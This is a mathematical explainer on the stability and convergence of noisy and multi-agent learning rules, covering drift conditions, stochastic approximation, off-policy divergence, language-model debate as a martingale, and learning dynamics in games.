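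For the opposite case, suppose an agent makes an error of size 1 in round t with probability 1/t, independently of other rounds. The mean square error in round t is 1/t, which goes to zero. But the sum of the probabilities, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, is infinite, so the errors never stop. On average there are about seven between round 1,000 and round 1,000,000. If the probability were 1/t², the errors would stop after finitely many rounds.

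Noise that doesn't fade rules out convergence to a point. An example is the rule x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + w(t), where w(t) is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. When the errors in this rule could not exceed 1, the state ended up within 5 of the target. Gaussian noise has no maximum, so the state leaves every bounded interval again and again and has no ultimate bound. Its variance v follows v(t+1) = 0.64v(t) + 1 and approaches 1/0.36, or 2.78. In the long run the state is outside the interval from −5 to 5 in about one round in 370, and outside −10 to 10 in about one in 500 million.

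It does have three weaker properties. It is *bounded in probability*, which means that for every ε > 0 there is an M such that P(|x(t)| > M) ≤ ε in every round. It is *mean-square bounded*, which means that E[x(t)²] never exceeds some number K. And it *converges to a stationary distribution*, which means that the probability distribution of x(t) approaches one that the rule leaves unchanged, even though x(t) itself keeps changing.

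### The drift condition

With noise, a Lyapunov function can't fall in every round, but it can fall on average. The *Foster–Lyapunov drift condition*, named partly after the statistician Gordon Foster, requires a nonnegative function V and constants a < 1 and b such that, from every state x,

E[V(x(t+1)) | x(t) = x] ≤ a·V(x) + b.

Far from the target V falls on average, and near it V may rise. Averaging both sides over all runs gives the same inequality as contraction with error did, and therefore

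E[V(x(t))] ≤ aᵗ·V(x(0)) + b/(1 − a).

For the Gaussian example and V = x², the condition holds with a = 0.64 and b = 1, so the bound on E[V] approaches 2.78, which is the exact value. Boundedness in probability follows because the probability that V exceeds a level c is at most E[V]/c. This second bound is crude, giving a 2.8% chance that x is outside −10 to 10, when the true figure is about two in a billion.

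A weaker drift still limits long-run averages. Suppose an agent answers one waiting message per round, and two new messages then arrive with probability 0.4. If q messages are waiting and V = q², the expected change in V is 1 − 0.4q for q ≥ 1 and 1.6 for q = 0, so it is never more than 1.6 − 0.4q. If the queue starts empty, the expected changes over many rounds add up to the expected final value of V, which can't be negative. So 0.4 times the average queue length is at most 1.6, and the average queue length is at most 4. The exact long-run average is 2.8.

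A drift condition limits how far the state strays but doesn't determine where it settles. Suppose an agent replaces a positive x with 0.8x + 2 and any other x with 0.8x − 2, plus an error of at most 1. V = x² meets the condition, but x settles around 10 if it starts positive and around −10 otherwise. *Yet another look at Harris' ergodic theorem for Markov chains* (2008) gives a second condition that rules this out. From every state where V is below a sufficiently high level, the next state must have at least a fixed positive probability of being drawn from the same common distribution. When both conditions hold, there is exactly one stationary distribution, and the distribution of the state converges to it exponentially.

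*A Novel Multi-Timescale Stability-Preserving Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Controller Framework for Adaptive Control* (Labbaf Khaniki, Taroodi and Safizadeh, 2025) describes a two-level controller for noisy systems, trained together with a neural network that serves as V. Training requires the expected rate of change of V, averaged over the stationary distribution of states, to be at most zero. The proof then applies this inequality at every moment of a run, when the states have a different distribution, and concludes that E[V] never exceeds its starting value. This step would be valid if the inequality held from every state, but the constraint covers only the stationary average.

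That step fails in a small example. Let x′ = −x plus continuous Gaussian noise of unit strength, and let V = x². The expected rate of change of V is 1 − 2x², which averages zero over the stationary distribution, so the constraint holds. Yet if x starts at 0, E[V] rises from 0 toward 1/2. The average is zero for any system with a stationary distribution, provided the means exist, because E[V] is constant under that distribution, so the constraint rules out none of these systems. The stronger version that is supposed to give convergence requires the average to be at most −α·E[V], and only a state that never leaves the target can satisfy it.

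Labbaf Khaniki and colleagues also assume that the stationary distribution exists, which is much of what a stability proof should establish. Imposing the drift inequality at every state would repair the argument. Their training penalises violations at individual states, but only at those it samples.

### From noisy updates to a differential equation

Most learning rules have the form

x(n+1) = x(n) + a(n)·[h(x(n)) + M(n+1)].

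Here x is the list of parameters that the agent learns, a(n) is the step size, h is the average update, and M is noise whose mean is zero given everything that has happened so far. Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro introduced this scheme, called *stochastic approximation*, in 1951. For example, if h(x) = μ − x and a(n) = 1/(n+1), then x is the running average of noisy observations of μ.

The *Robbins–Monro conditions* require the step sizes a(n) to sum to infinity and their squares to sum to a finite number. The first condition keeps the agent from getting stuck partway, as the agent with the quickly declining learning rate did at half its starting value. The second limits the total variance from the noise.

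Together they make the noisy updates follow a differential equation:

1. Let update n take a(n) units of time on an imaginary clock. Because the steps add up to infinity, the clock never stops.
2. Over a stretch of clock time, the noise adds the sum of a(n)M(n+1). If the variance of M is bounded, the variance of this sum is at most a multiple of the sum of a(n)², which goes to zero for later and later stretches.
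3. What remains is x(n+1) ≈ x(n) + a(n)h(x(n)). This is the usual way to compute x′ = h(x) in small steps, and the steps keep getting smaller.

When time is measured as the sum of the step sizes a(n), each unit of time takes more updates as the steps shrink. With a(n) = 1/(n+1), the unit that begins at update 1,000 ends near update 2,718, and the next ends near update 7,390.

*Stochastic approximation in non-markovian environments revisited* (Borkar, 2026) states the general result, due to Michel Benaïm. Almost surely, x(n) approaches an *internally chain transitive* invariant set of the differential equation. In such a set, you can get from any point to any other by following the equation and making arbitrarily small jumps. If the equation has a globally asymptotically stable equilibrium, that point is the only bounded set of this kind, and x(n) converges to it. If the equation is the rotation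 x′ = y, y′ = −x, any circle around the origin is such a set, so the theorem allows the agent to keep circling.

### Keeping the iterates bounded

Borkar's statement omits the required hypothesis that x(n) stays bounded. For example, if h(x) = x, there is no noise and x starts at 1, then x(n) goes to infinity, but the only internally chain transitive set is the point 0.

A stable differential equation doesn't guarantee boundedness either. Every solution of x′ = −x³ converges to zero. But with step sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, an agent that starts at 3 goes to −24, then 6,888, then about −109 billion, because the overshoot grows much faster than the step sizes shrink.

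Many convergence theorems assume that x(n) stays bounded or keeps returning to some bounded region. *The O.D.E. Method for Convergence of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (Borkar and Meyn, 2000) calls this a bottleneck in applying the method. One way to keep the parameters bounded is to clip them. *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2024) points out that clipping adds a term to the differential equation that usually takes strong domain knowledge to analyse. The agent may also settle at the clipping limit, as the doubling score did earlier, even if that is not an equilibrium of the original equation.

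Borkar and Meyn's own condition concerns how h looks from far away. Define

h∞(x) = the limit of h(rx)/r as r → ∞.

The function h∞ keeps only the terms of h that grow in proportion to x. Suppose that h is Lipschitz (its changes are at most a fixed multiple of the changes in x), that the variance of the noise is at most C(1 + |x|²), and that the steps are at most 1 and meet the Robbins–Monro conditions. If 0 is an asymptotically stable equilibrium of x′ = h∞(x), then x(n) stays bounded almost surely. The proof divides a very distant state by its size r. The rescaled trajectory then nearly follows x′ = h∞(x), which at least halves its size within a fixed amount of clock time, so distant states come back.

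| h(x) | h∞(x) | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 sin x − x | −x | Bounded, although there are several equilibria |
| −x/(1 + x²) | 0 | No conclusion, because the pull fades far away |
| x | x | The condition fails, and x(n) can run off |
| −x³ | No limit | The theorem doesn't apply, and x(n) can run off |

If x′ = h(x) also has a globally asymptotically stable equilibrium, x(n) converges to it almost surely.

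### Noise with memory

Borkar and Meyn's theorem requires noise whose mean is zero given the past. An agent that learns from one continuous run gets *Markovian* noise, because each observation depends on the one before. Earlier extensions of the theorem to this case required strong assumptions. *The ODE Method for Asymptotic Statistics in Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that one extension required the equation at infinity to be stable under the worst possible sequence of noise. According to Liu and colleagues, the 2021 paper itself requires a drift condition on the noise and a bound on an eighth moment.

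Liu and colleagues prove boundedness when h∞ is stable only on average. They assume either a drift condition with a second moment or noise that averages out fast enough compared with the step sizes. For steps proportional to 1/n, the law of large numbers is enough. Steps that shrink more slowly, such as 1/n^0.7, require a sharper law, which nobody has established for some of the reinforcement-learning algorithms that motivated the theorem. *Stochastic Recursive Inclusions under Biased Perturbations* (2026) extends boundedness to updates with a systematic bias.

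Agents that read a long transcript may not fit the Markovian case either. Borkar treats noise that depends on the whole past, with transformers (the networks behind language models) as his main example. The parameters still follow a differential equation, but the distant past can affect which one. If something in the first few observations influences all later ones, two runs of the same learning rule can have different limits. Borkar offers this as a way to think about transformers, but his idealised model has unlimited memory, which real transformers lack.

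### How large the steps can be

The right step sizes depend on the noise and the kind of convergence wanted. In *Almost Sure Convergence of Nonlinear Stochastic Approximation*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) assume a Lyapunov function that falls on average and noise whose p-th moment E|M|ᵖ is bounded. They prove almost sure convergence for steps proportional to 1/n^ξ whenever 1/p < ξ ≤ 1. Under this condition, ξ must exceed 1/2 if the noise has only a finite variance (p = 2), 1/4 if it has a finite fourth moment, and 2/3 if p is only 1.5.

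They also show that almost sure convergence can fail when ξ ≤ 1/p, as the agent with errors of probability 1/t illustrates. Let the noise in round n be n^ξ or −n^ξ with total probability 1/n, and zero otherwise. Its p-th moment is n^(ξp−1), which stays bounded for ξ ≤ 1/p. But with a step size of 1/n^ξ, each nonzero noise term causes a jump of size 1, and these jumps never stop. For p = 2 and ξ = 0.4, the agent still converges in mean square, so a proof of mean-square convergence doesn't show that a single run settles.

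Agents that have to keep adapting often use a constant step size α, because a declining one makes them respond more and more slowly. With a constant step size, they reach a neighbourhood of the target, not the target itself. Borkar and Meyn calculate that for h(x) = −(x − q) with independent noise of variance σ², the mean-square error approaches ασ²/(2 − α).

| Step size α | Typical long-run error, with σ = 1 | Updates to halve the starting error |
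|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 4 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 35 |
| 0.002 | 0.03 | 347 |

Cutting the step size α by a factor of 100 makes the long-run error about ten times smaller and the approach to the target about a hundred times slower. *Constant-Stepsize Stochastic Approximation* (2026) proves more generally that the long-run distribution concentrates at the target as α goes to zero. With Markovian noise, the error bound in *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) has an extra factor for the time the noise takes to become nearly independent of its past, which grows like log(1/α).

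### Learning at two speeds

Many systems learn two things at once, such as estimates of how good actions are and a policy for choosing them. In a *two-timescale* scheme, the ratio of the slow step size to the fast one goes to zero. The fast part then behaves as if the slow part were frozen, and the slow part behaves as if the fast part had already reached equilibrium. A proof can therefore analyze two simpler equations in turn, though it still requires the learned values to stay bounded.

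Suppose that an agent's setting x and a supervisor's target y follow

x′ = −x + 2y, y′ = s(y − x),

where s is the supervisor's relative speed. If y is frozen, x converges to 2y. Putting x = 2y into the second equation gives y′ = −sy, which also converges. For this pair, the two-step analysis gives the right answer whenever s < 1. At s = 1 the pair cycles forever, and above 1 it diverges, although neither separate equation has changed its verdict.

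Step sizes can also meet the conditions and still be too small for a convergence theorem to be useful in practice. The high-level policy of Labbaf Khaniki and colleagues uses steps of 0.0001/(1 + k). These sum to infinity, but the first million sum to only 0.0014. Training also clips each gradient to a length of 1, so the parameters can move by at most 0.0014 in a million updates. A theorem about their limit is not useful for predicting the result of a run of this length.

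### A learning rule that diverges without an opponent

In *off-policy* learning, an agent learns the value of one way of acting from data produced by another. chizkidd (2026), in notes on Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement-learning textbook, describes a simple case in which this goes wrong. Two states have estimated values w and 2w, so a single weight w determines both. Suppose the first state leads to the second and all rewards are zero, so the correct weight is 0.

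*Temporal-difference learning* moves the estimate for a state towards the reward plus γ times the estimate for the next state. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the importance of later rewards. For the step from the first state to the second, the update is

w ← w + α(0 + γ·2w − w) = [1 + α(2γ − 1)]·w.

If the agent repeats only this update, w grows whenever γ > 1/2. Raising w raises the estimate for the first state, but it raises the target by 2γ times as much, so the gap between them widens. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, a weight of 1 becomes about 11,500 after 100 updates, even without noise or another learner. Robbins–Monro steps don't help, because the condition that keeps an agent from getting stuck also lets w grow without limit. With α = 1/n, w grows almost in proportion to n.

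The instability comes from the mix of data. Suppose that the second state ends the episode. An update there multiplies w by 1 − 4α. If a share p of the updates is at the first state, the average update is

h(w) = [p(2γ − 1) − 4(1 − p)]·w.

At γ = 0.99, this shrinks w as long as p is below about 0.80. An agent that learns from its own episodes visits both states equally often, so p is 0.5 and w converges to zero on average. Off-policy data can have any p, including values too high for w to shrink.

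Divergence of this kind requires shared weights, targets built from the agent's own estimates, and off-policy data. *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015) recounts that Q-learning, a well-known off-policy method, has been proved to converge when the agent keeps a separate entry for every state and action instead of sharing weights. Another remedy is to change the update. *Baird Counterexample is Solved* (Yao, 2023) reports that gradient temporal-difference methods, which use two timescales, removed the divergence on a classic test problem from 1995 but converge very slowly there.

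### Debate as a random walk

A process can also converge without heading anywhere in particular. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, propose such a model for language models that debate a question. Each agent keeps a count for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the counts. After each round, the agent adds one to the count of every answer it saw, including its own. Let S be an agent's total count and p the share of the correct answer. If the agent sees m answers, c of them correct, the new share is

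p + [m/(S + m)]·(c/m − p).

This is stochastic approximation, with steps that shrink roughly like 1/t. If an agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it sees, the mean of c/m is p, so h = 0. The belief is then a *martingale*, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. Choi and colleagues show that the condition holds for identical agents that all see one another, and for an agent that only rereads its own answers. It can fail when agents are arranged in a line or a ring.

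A martingale that stays between 0 and 1 converges almost surely, so the agents' beliefs settle. But every p is an equilibrium, and the noise in the early rounds determines which one a run reaches. For example, suppose one agent rereads its own answers, starting with a count of 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one. Its final belief in the right answer, averaged over runs, is still 60%. But in about 25% of runs that belief settles below 50%, and the probability that it converges to certainty is zero.

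The theorem is about each agent's belief, but users usually see the result of a vote. Five independent agents that are each right with probability 0.6 produce a correct majority 68% of the time. If they start with counts of 6 for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one and debate for a long time, this drops to about 66%, because each agent's random errors now influence the others. Choi and colleagues found a larger loss in experiments on seven benchmarks. Five copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.9% on average with a vote and no debate, and 70.5% after five rounds of debate in which every agent saw every answer.

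Choi and colleagues describe the agents' mean accuracy as essentially flat over the rounds, which is what a martingale predicts. This is true for most benchmarks, but on formal logic Qwen's accuracy fell in every round, from 49.4% to 40.5%, which looks more like a drift towards wrong answers. A flat average is also weak evidence of a martingale. If every group moved towards its initial majority, accuracy would rise on easy questions and fall on hard ones, and the average could stay level even though each group's path was predictable. A more direct test reran the next round five times from the same point and gave accuracies within about two percentage points of the previous round's, but it covered only formal logic and agents arranged in a ring.

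The result therefore shows only that debate can't find the truth without something that favours correct answers. Choi and colleagues supplied this by freezing any agent once it answered correctly, which raised accuracy on formal logic after five rounds from 50% to 68%. Freezing agents this way requires knowing the correct answer. Two practical variants that favour the previous round's majority also beat ordinary debate, but their average scores were lower than the simple vote's.

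Later papers look for such a force in the debate itself. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), agents weight answers by stated confidence, which raises the expected belief in the right answer if confidence correlates with correctness. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) argues that the martingale result need not apply to open-ended writing, because there is no fixed list of answers to count.

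*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares the result with work by Hu and colleagues that seems to contradict it, proving that debate beats a vote under certain conditions. Hu and colleagues assume, among other things, that some agent already has a good answer, which makes the next round better than it would otherwise be. This assumption is compatible with the martingale, since in Choi and colleagues' model, too, every correct answer an agent sees raises its belief in the correct answer.

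Even if the expected belief in the right answer rises, the belief may not converge to the truth. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains agents to criticise what they read and assumes that this adds at least a fixed amount of drift towards the right answer in the early rounds. If the drift then stops, the belief is a martingale again, and its expected value stays at the level it reached in those rounds.

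## Agents that learn against one another

The convergence theorems for a single learner assume that its average update h depends only on its own parameters. When its environment consists of other learners, h also depends on their parameters, which change as they learn. A single agent that reduces a loss by small gradient steps can use the loss itself as a Lyapunov function. This argument fails with two agents because each agent's loss also depends on the other's choices. An agent's own step may lower its loss by 1 while the other's step raises it by 2.

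A proof can treat all the agents as one large learner. This makes h a fixed function again, so the theorems on noisy updates apply, but the proof must still show that the differential equation x′ = h(x) is stable. When the agents have different goals, this equation usually isn't descent on any single function. Showing that each agent settles when the others are held fixed isn't enough, as the pair of stable agents with a spillover of 0.6 showed.

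### What learning agents could converge to

A *game* consists of a set of players, the actions available to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. A player using a *mixed strategy* chooses each action with a fixed probability. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies.

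At a Nash equilibrium, the players randomise independently. In a *correlated equilibrium*, a mediator draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and tells each player only its own action. No player gains by replacing the recommended action with another. A traffic light is such a mediator for two drivers at a crossing. In a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, no player gains by committing to one action before hearing the recommendation. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

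Suppose a mediator in rock-paper-scissors always recommends the same action to both players, choosing each action a third of the time. If both players follow the recommendation, every round is a draw. A player who instead commits in advance to a single action wins, loses and draws equally often, which is no better on average, so the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But it isn't a correlated equilibrium, because a player who is told to play rock knows that the other was told the same and would gain by playing paper.

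### Low regret and average play

*Regret* compares a player's earnings with those of the best single action in hindsight. With u for the player's payoff, its regret after T rounds is

R(T) = max over actions a of Σ [u(a, the others' actions in round t) − u(all actions in round t)],

where the sum runs over the T rounds. A learning rule has *no regret* if R(T)/T goes to zero, or at least doesn't stay above it.

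Suppose that every player's regret R(T) after T rounds is at most εT, and that a mediator draws each combination of actions with the frequency at which it occurred in those rounds. A player who obeys the mediator expects its average payoff from the T rounds. A player who commits to action a expects what a would have earned on average in those rounds. The second payoff exceeds the first by at most R(T)/T, so no player gains more than ε by committing. If ε goes to zero, the frequencies approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In a two-player *zero-sum* game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, each player's own frequencies also approach a Nash equilibrium strategy.

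This argument uses only totals, so it gives no information about the last iterate, the players' current play. If two players both play rock, then paper, then scissors at the same time and repeat this cycle forever, they change their actions every round, even though neither player's regret ever exceeds 1 and their average play approaches the coarse equilibrium above.

Many no-regret rules belong to the *follow-the-regularized-leader* family. Each player keeps a running score of what each action would have earned, and chooses the mixed strategy with the best average score minus a penalty for lopsided strategies. With an entropy penalty, an action's probability is proportional to e raised to its score. Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning*, recall that in continuous time such a player's regret never exceeds a constant.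 For the entropy penalty and three actions, the constant is log 3, or about 1.1. Even this strong bound is compatible with any long-run behaviour. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, list learning rules with good averages whose current play diverges, repeats itself or is chaotic.

### The game xy

Let one player choose a number x to make xy small, while the other chooses y to make it large. The only Nash equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both take gradient steps of size η at the same time, the next state is

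(x − ηy, y + ηx).

If the agents start a round at (x, y), their squared distance from the equilibrium after that round is (x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)². The cross terms cancel, leaving (1 + η²)(x² + y²). With η = 0.1, each round multiplies the squared distance by 1.01.

In the *extragradient* method, both players first compute a trial step, then return to where they were and take the real step using the gradients at the trial point. The minimiser reacts to y + ηx instead of y, and the maximiser to x − ηy instead of x, so the next state is

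((1 − η²)x − ηy, (1 − η²)y + ηx).

Each round now multiplies the squared distance by (1 − η²)² + η² = 1 − η² + η⁴, which is 0.9901 for η = 0.1. The *optimistic* method gets a similar effect without a trial step by using twice the current gradient minus the previous one, so its state must include the previous round. The table shows the distance from equilibrium when starting at (1, 0).

| Method, with η = 0.1 | Factor for the squared distance | Distance after 100 rounds | Distance after 1,000 rounds |
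|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous gradient steps | 1.01 | 1.64 | 145 |
| Extragradient | 0.9901 | 0.61 | 0.0069 |
| Optimistic | about 0.9899 | 0.61 | 0.0063 |

After 1,000 rounds, the players using simultaneous gradient steps are about 21,000 times as far from equilibrium as those using extragradient. Smaller steps slow this growth but don't reverse it. If the step sizes shrink in line with the Robbins–Monro conditions, the distance levels off because the squared step sizes have a finite sum. The players still circle the equilibrium forever, since the sum of the step sizes themselves is infinite.

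The extragradient players in this game make the same moves as ordinary gradient players would if the minimiser had an extra cost of 0.05x² and the maximiser one of 0.05y², so the trial step damps their motion. This damping fails if the steps are too long, because 1 − η² + η⁴ equals 1 at η = 1 and is greater than 1 for larger η. It also fails if only one player takes the trial step. When only the maximiser does, x² − ηxy + y² stays constant and the pair moves around the equilibrium on an ellipse, at a distance between 0.97 and 1.03. An agent that joins the group with a different learning rule can therefore stop the group from converging without obviously misbehaving.

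### Cycling, divergence and chaos

As the step size goes to zero, the simultaneous updates become the rotation x′ = −y, y′ = x. The distance from equilibrium then stays constant, but the average of x up to time T is (y(T) − y(0))/T, which is within 0.002 of zero after 1,000 units of time.

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved that almost every trajectory of follow-the-regularized-leader in a zero-sum game is *Poincaré recurrent*, meaning that it returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The result holds in continuous time, whatever penalty each player uses, and also covers networks of players whose payoffs sum to zero. The game must have an equilibrium that gives every action a positive probability. Without that condition the result would be false, because a *strict* Nash equilibrium, where any player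 who switched alone would do worse, attracts nearby trajectories.

The proof uses Henri Poincaré's theorem that a bounded, volume-preserving flow returns close to almost all of its starting points. A player's scores change at rates that depend only on the other players' strategies, so a small cloud of starting scores keeps its volume as it moves and can't shrink to a point. A conserved quantity, which in the game xy is the squared distance, keeps the differences between scores bounded.

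Agents that act in rounds do worse. The *multiplicative weights* rule is the round-by-round version with the entropy penalty. Take matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins 1 if they match while the other wins 1 if they differ. Let p and q be the two players' log-odds of heads, ln(P(heads)/P(tails)). Using expected payoffs, the rule gives

p(t+1) = p + 2η·tanh(q/2), q(t+1) = q − 2η·tanh(p/2).

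The function H = ln cosh(p/2) + ln cosh(q/2) is bowl-shaped, with its lowest point at the equilibrium, where both players mix evenly. Each step is at right angles to the slope of H, and because H curves upward, the step ends at a higher value. H therefore rises in every round, for every step size, from any start except the equilibrium. The argument that showed Lyapunov functions fall to zero also shows that H rises without limit, so the players' strategies approach the edge, where some probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Yet with η = 0.1, neither player's average regret can exceed about 0.05 in the long run.

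Bailey and Piliouras proved in 2018 that multiplicative weights diverges in this way in two-player zero-sum games whose equilibrium is fully mixed. Cheung and Piliouras proved in 2019 that the rule is chaotic in zero-sum games with a constant step size. In matching pennies, each round multiplies the area of a small region of log-odds by 1 + η²/(cosh²(p/2)·cosh²(q/2)), which is more than 1, so small uncertainties spread. Their result concerns the accumulated payoffs, or scores, and very different scores can produce nearly the same strategy. For example, scores of 20 and 40 both make a player nearly certain to choose the same action.

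### One rule for every game

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that no *uncoupled* learning rule can avoid these cycles in every game. A rule is uncoupled if each player updates its strategy using everyone's current strategies and its own payoff function, but not the other players' payoff functions. Most practical learning rules are uncoupled, since agents rarely know one another's payoff functions.

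One of their proofs uses three players in a circle who each choose heads or tails and win 1 by differing from the next player. In the only Nash equilibrium, all three choose heads and tails with equal probability. If one of player 3's two ways of winning is worth 1.1 instead of 1, the equilibrium changes. Player 1 must now choose one of its actions with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 0.524, to keep player 3 indifferent between heads and tails. Players 2 and 3 still choose each with equal probability.

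Player 1's own payoffs haven't changed, so an uncoupled player 1 moves exactly as it did in the original game. It must stay at 0.524 in the new game, because that is the equilibrium, so it also stays there in the original game if the others mix evenly. Other payoffs for player 3 give the same conclusion for every probability near 0.5, so player 1 doesn't correct its own small displacements. By symmetry, neither do the others. The matrix describing motion near the equilibrium therefore has only zeros on its diagonal. Its eigenvalues add up to the sum of that diagonal, which is zero, so they can't all have the negative real parts that Hart and Mas-Colell's stability condition requires.

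The theorem covers smooth, deterministic differential equations whose state is the current strategies. It shows that no single uncoupled rule of this kind converges to Nash equilibrium in all games in a neighbourhood of this one, however small the neighbourhood. The theorem still allows convergence in any particular game, and Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules do converge in two-player zero-sum games, two-player potential games and games that players can solve by discarding dominated strategies. Other uncoupled rules lead to correlated equilibria in every game.

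Randomness and memory also affect whether play converges. *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) shows that random experimentation and a memory of the last two rounds are enough for almost sure convergence to a *pure* Nash equilibrium, one without mixing, whenever the game has one. With a memory of one round, no uncoupled rule that stays the same over time achieves this in every such game. But *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simple rule with one round of memory succeeds in all but a small fraction of these games. In each round, every player switches to its best response with some fixed probability and otherwise repeats its action. Among games without ties that have a pure equilibrium, the share in which this rule might fail shrinks exponentially with the number of players, as long as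 each player has few enough actions.

That count weights every possible preference ordering equally, but tasks designed for AI agents aren't drawn at random from those orderings. The result also gives no upper bound on how long convergence takes.

### A game whose equilibria form a loop

Milionis and colleagues dropped the requirement that the dynamics be uncoupled and asked whether any dynamics could have exactly the Nash equilibria as its long-run set. Their definition of a long-run set uses *chain recurrence*. A state is chain recurrent if the system can return to it by alternately following the dynamics for a time and making arbitrarily small jumps. Every state of the rotation is chain recurrent, and so is every state of the earlier flow round a circle with speed 1 − cos θ. All trajectories of that flow converge to θ = 0, but a tiny jump past that point sends the state all the way round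 again.

Charles Conley proved that every continuous dynamical system on a compact space has a function that decreases along trajectories outside the chain recurrent set and is constant on each connected piece of that set. Requiring the chain recurrent set to consist exactly of the Nash equilibria therefore amounts to requiring a certain kind of Lyapunov function.

In the game that Milionis and colleagues use, each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

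| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row 2 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Row 3 | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Every cell is a Nash equilibrium except row 1 with column 2, row 2 with column 1, and row 3 with column 3. From row 1 and column 1, the column player can switch to column 3, and then the row player can switch to row 2, each without lowering their own payoff. By continuing to alternate in this way, the players can pass through all six equilibria and return to the first. Every mixture between one equilibrium and the next is also an equilibrium, so the equilibria form a closed loop.

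If this loop were the whole chain recurrent set, all trajectories would approach it, and after a long enough time the dynamics would have carried the entire strategy space into a thin ring around it. The strategy space has no holes, so it contains a disc whose edge is the loop. The dynamics would carry this disc into the ring, while its edge stayed on the loop and still ran once round the ring. No disc inside a ring can have such an edge, so no continuous, deterministic dynamics without memory has exactly these equilibria as its chain recurrent set.

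The game is *degenerate*, because it depends on exact ties between payoffs. Almost any small change to the payoffs breaks the ties and leaves separate equilibria. For a game without such ties, Milionis and colleagues give a simple dynamics that works. It moves the state straight towards one chosen equilibrium, at a speed that is zero at every equilibrium. In the degenerate game, this rule also takes every trajectory to an equilibrium. But tiny jumps can then carry the state along the loop to an equilibrium further from the target, where it can start moving towards the target again. This makes states outside the loop chain recurrent, which cannot happen when the equilibria are separate.

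For approximate equilibria, the impossibility doesn't depend on exact ties. Suppose the long-run set must consist of all strategies from which no player could gain more than some small amount by switching. This requirement can't be met for a set of games with positive measure. The proof works for amounts up to about 0.09 when payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that this notion of convergence is demanding. If a rule only has to reach some Nash equilibrium from every start, suitable dynamics exist for every game, even if a Lyapunov function must also fall at every state that isn't a Nash equilibrium. For example, the rule can move straight to a chosen equilibrium. The 2022 theorem therefore doesn't show that agents can't reach Nash equilibria.

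The same kind of loop can occur when the players' payoffs aren't concave in their own choices, as when they train neural networks. Learning rules then usually aim for *first-order* equilibria, where no player can improve its payoff at a positive rate by slightly changing its own choice. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) constructs a zero-sum game with quadratic payoffs in which each player chooses three numbers between 0 and 1. Its first-order equilibria form a six-edge loop and one isolated point. No continuous, deterministic rule that leaves all these equilibria unchanged can make the whole set both Lyapunov stable and attractive from every starting point. The result covers gradient, extragradient, optimistic and momentum methods, even with changing step sizes. A version for approximate equilibria holds for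 an open set of games. The result doesn't cover random or discontinuous rules, or rules that converge to only some of the equilibria.

### Games with guarantees

In a *potential game*, whenever one player changes its action, a single function Φ of all players' actions changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. The negative of Φ then serves as a Lyapunov function. If the game is finite and players make improving moves one at a time, each move raises Φ, so the moves must eventually stop, and they can stop only at a pure Nash equilibrium.

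Suppose that 50 agents choose between two servers, and each agent's waiting time is the number of agents on its server. If all start on one server and move one at a time, they reach an even split after 25 moves. If all react at once, they keep switching together between the two servers forever. The game is the same in both cases, so a proof for a potential game has to specify who moves when. If each agent moves only with a fixed probability, the group reaches the even split with probability 1, but it may overshoot many times first.

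Loops of four moves can be used to test whether a game has a potential. In each loop, two players take turns switching between two actions each until they are back where they began. A potential exists exactly when the gains to the player making each move add up to zero over every such loop. Two agents choosing between two servers gain 1, −1, 1 and −1, for a total of zero. The players in matching pennies gain 2 on each move, for a total of 8, so that game has no potential.

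Johnston and colleagues show that potential games are extremely rare among games with a pure equilibrium. This rarity matters less to a designer who sets the payoffs, because giving every agent the same group payoff always creates a potential game. The equilibrium can still be bad. Suppose two agents each receive 2 when both choose A, 1 when both choose B and 0 otherwise. If both are choosing B, neither gains by switching to A on its own, even though both would do better at A.

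*Monotone games* are the other large class. Let z be the list of all players' choices and F(z) the list of each player's gradient of its own cost. The game is monotone if

(F(z) − F(w))·(z − w) ≥ 0 for all z and w,

and *strongly monotone* if the left side is at least m|z − w|² for some m > 0. Suppose that F also changes by at most L times the change in z. If two groups of players take gradient steps of size s from z and w, the squared distance between them is multiplied by at most

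1 − 2sm + s²L².

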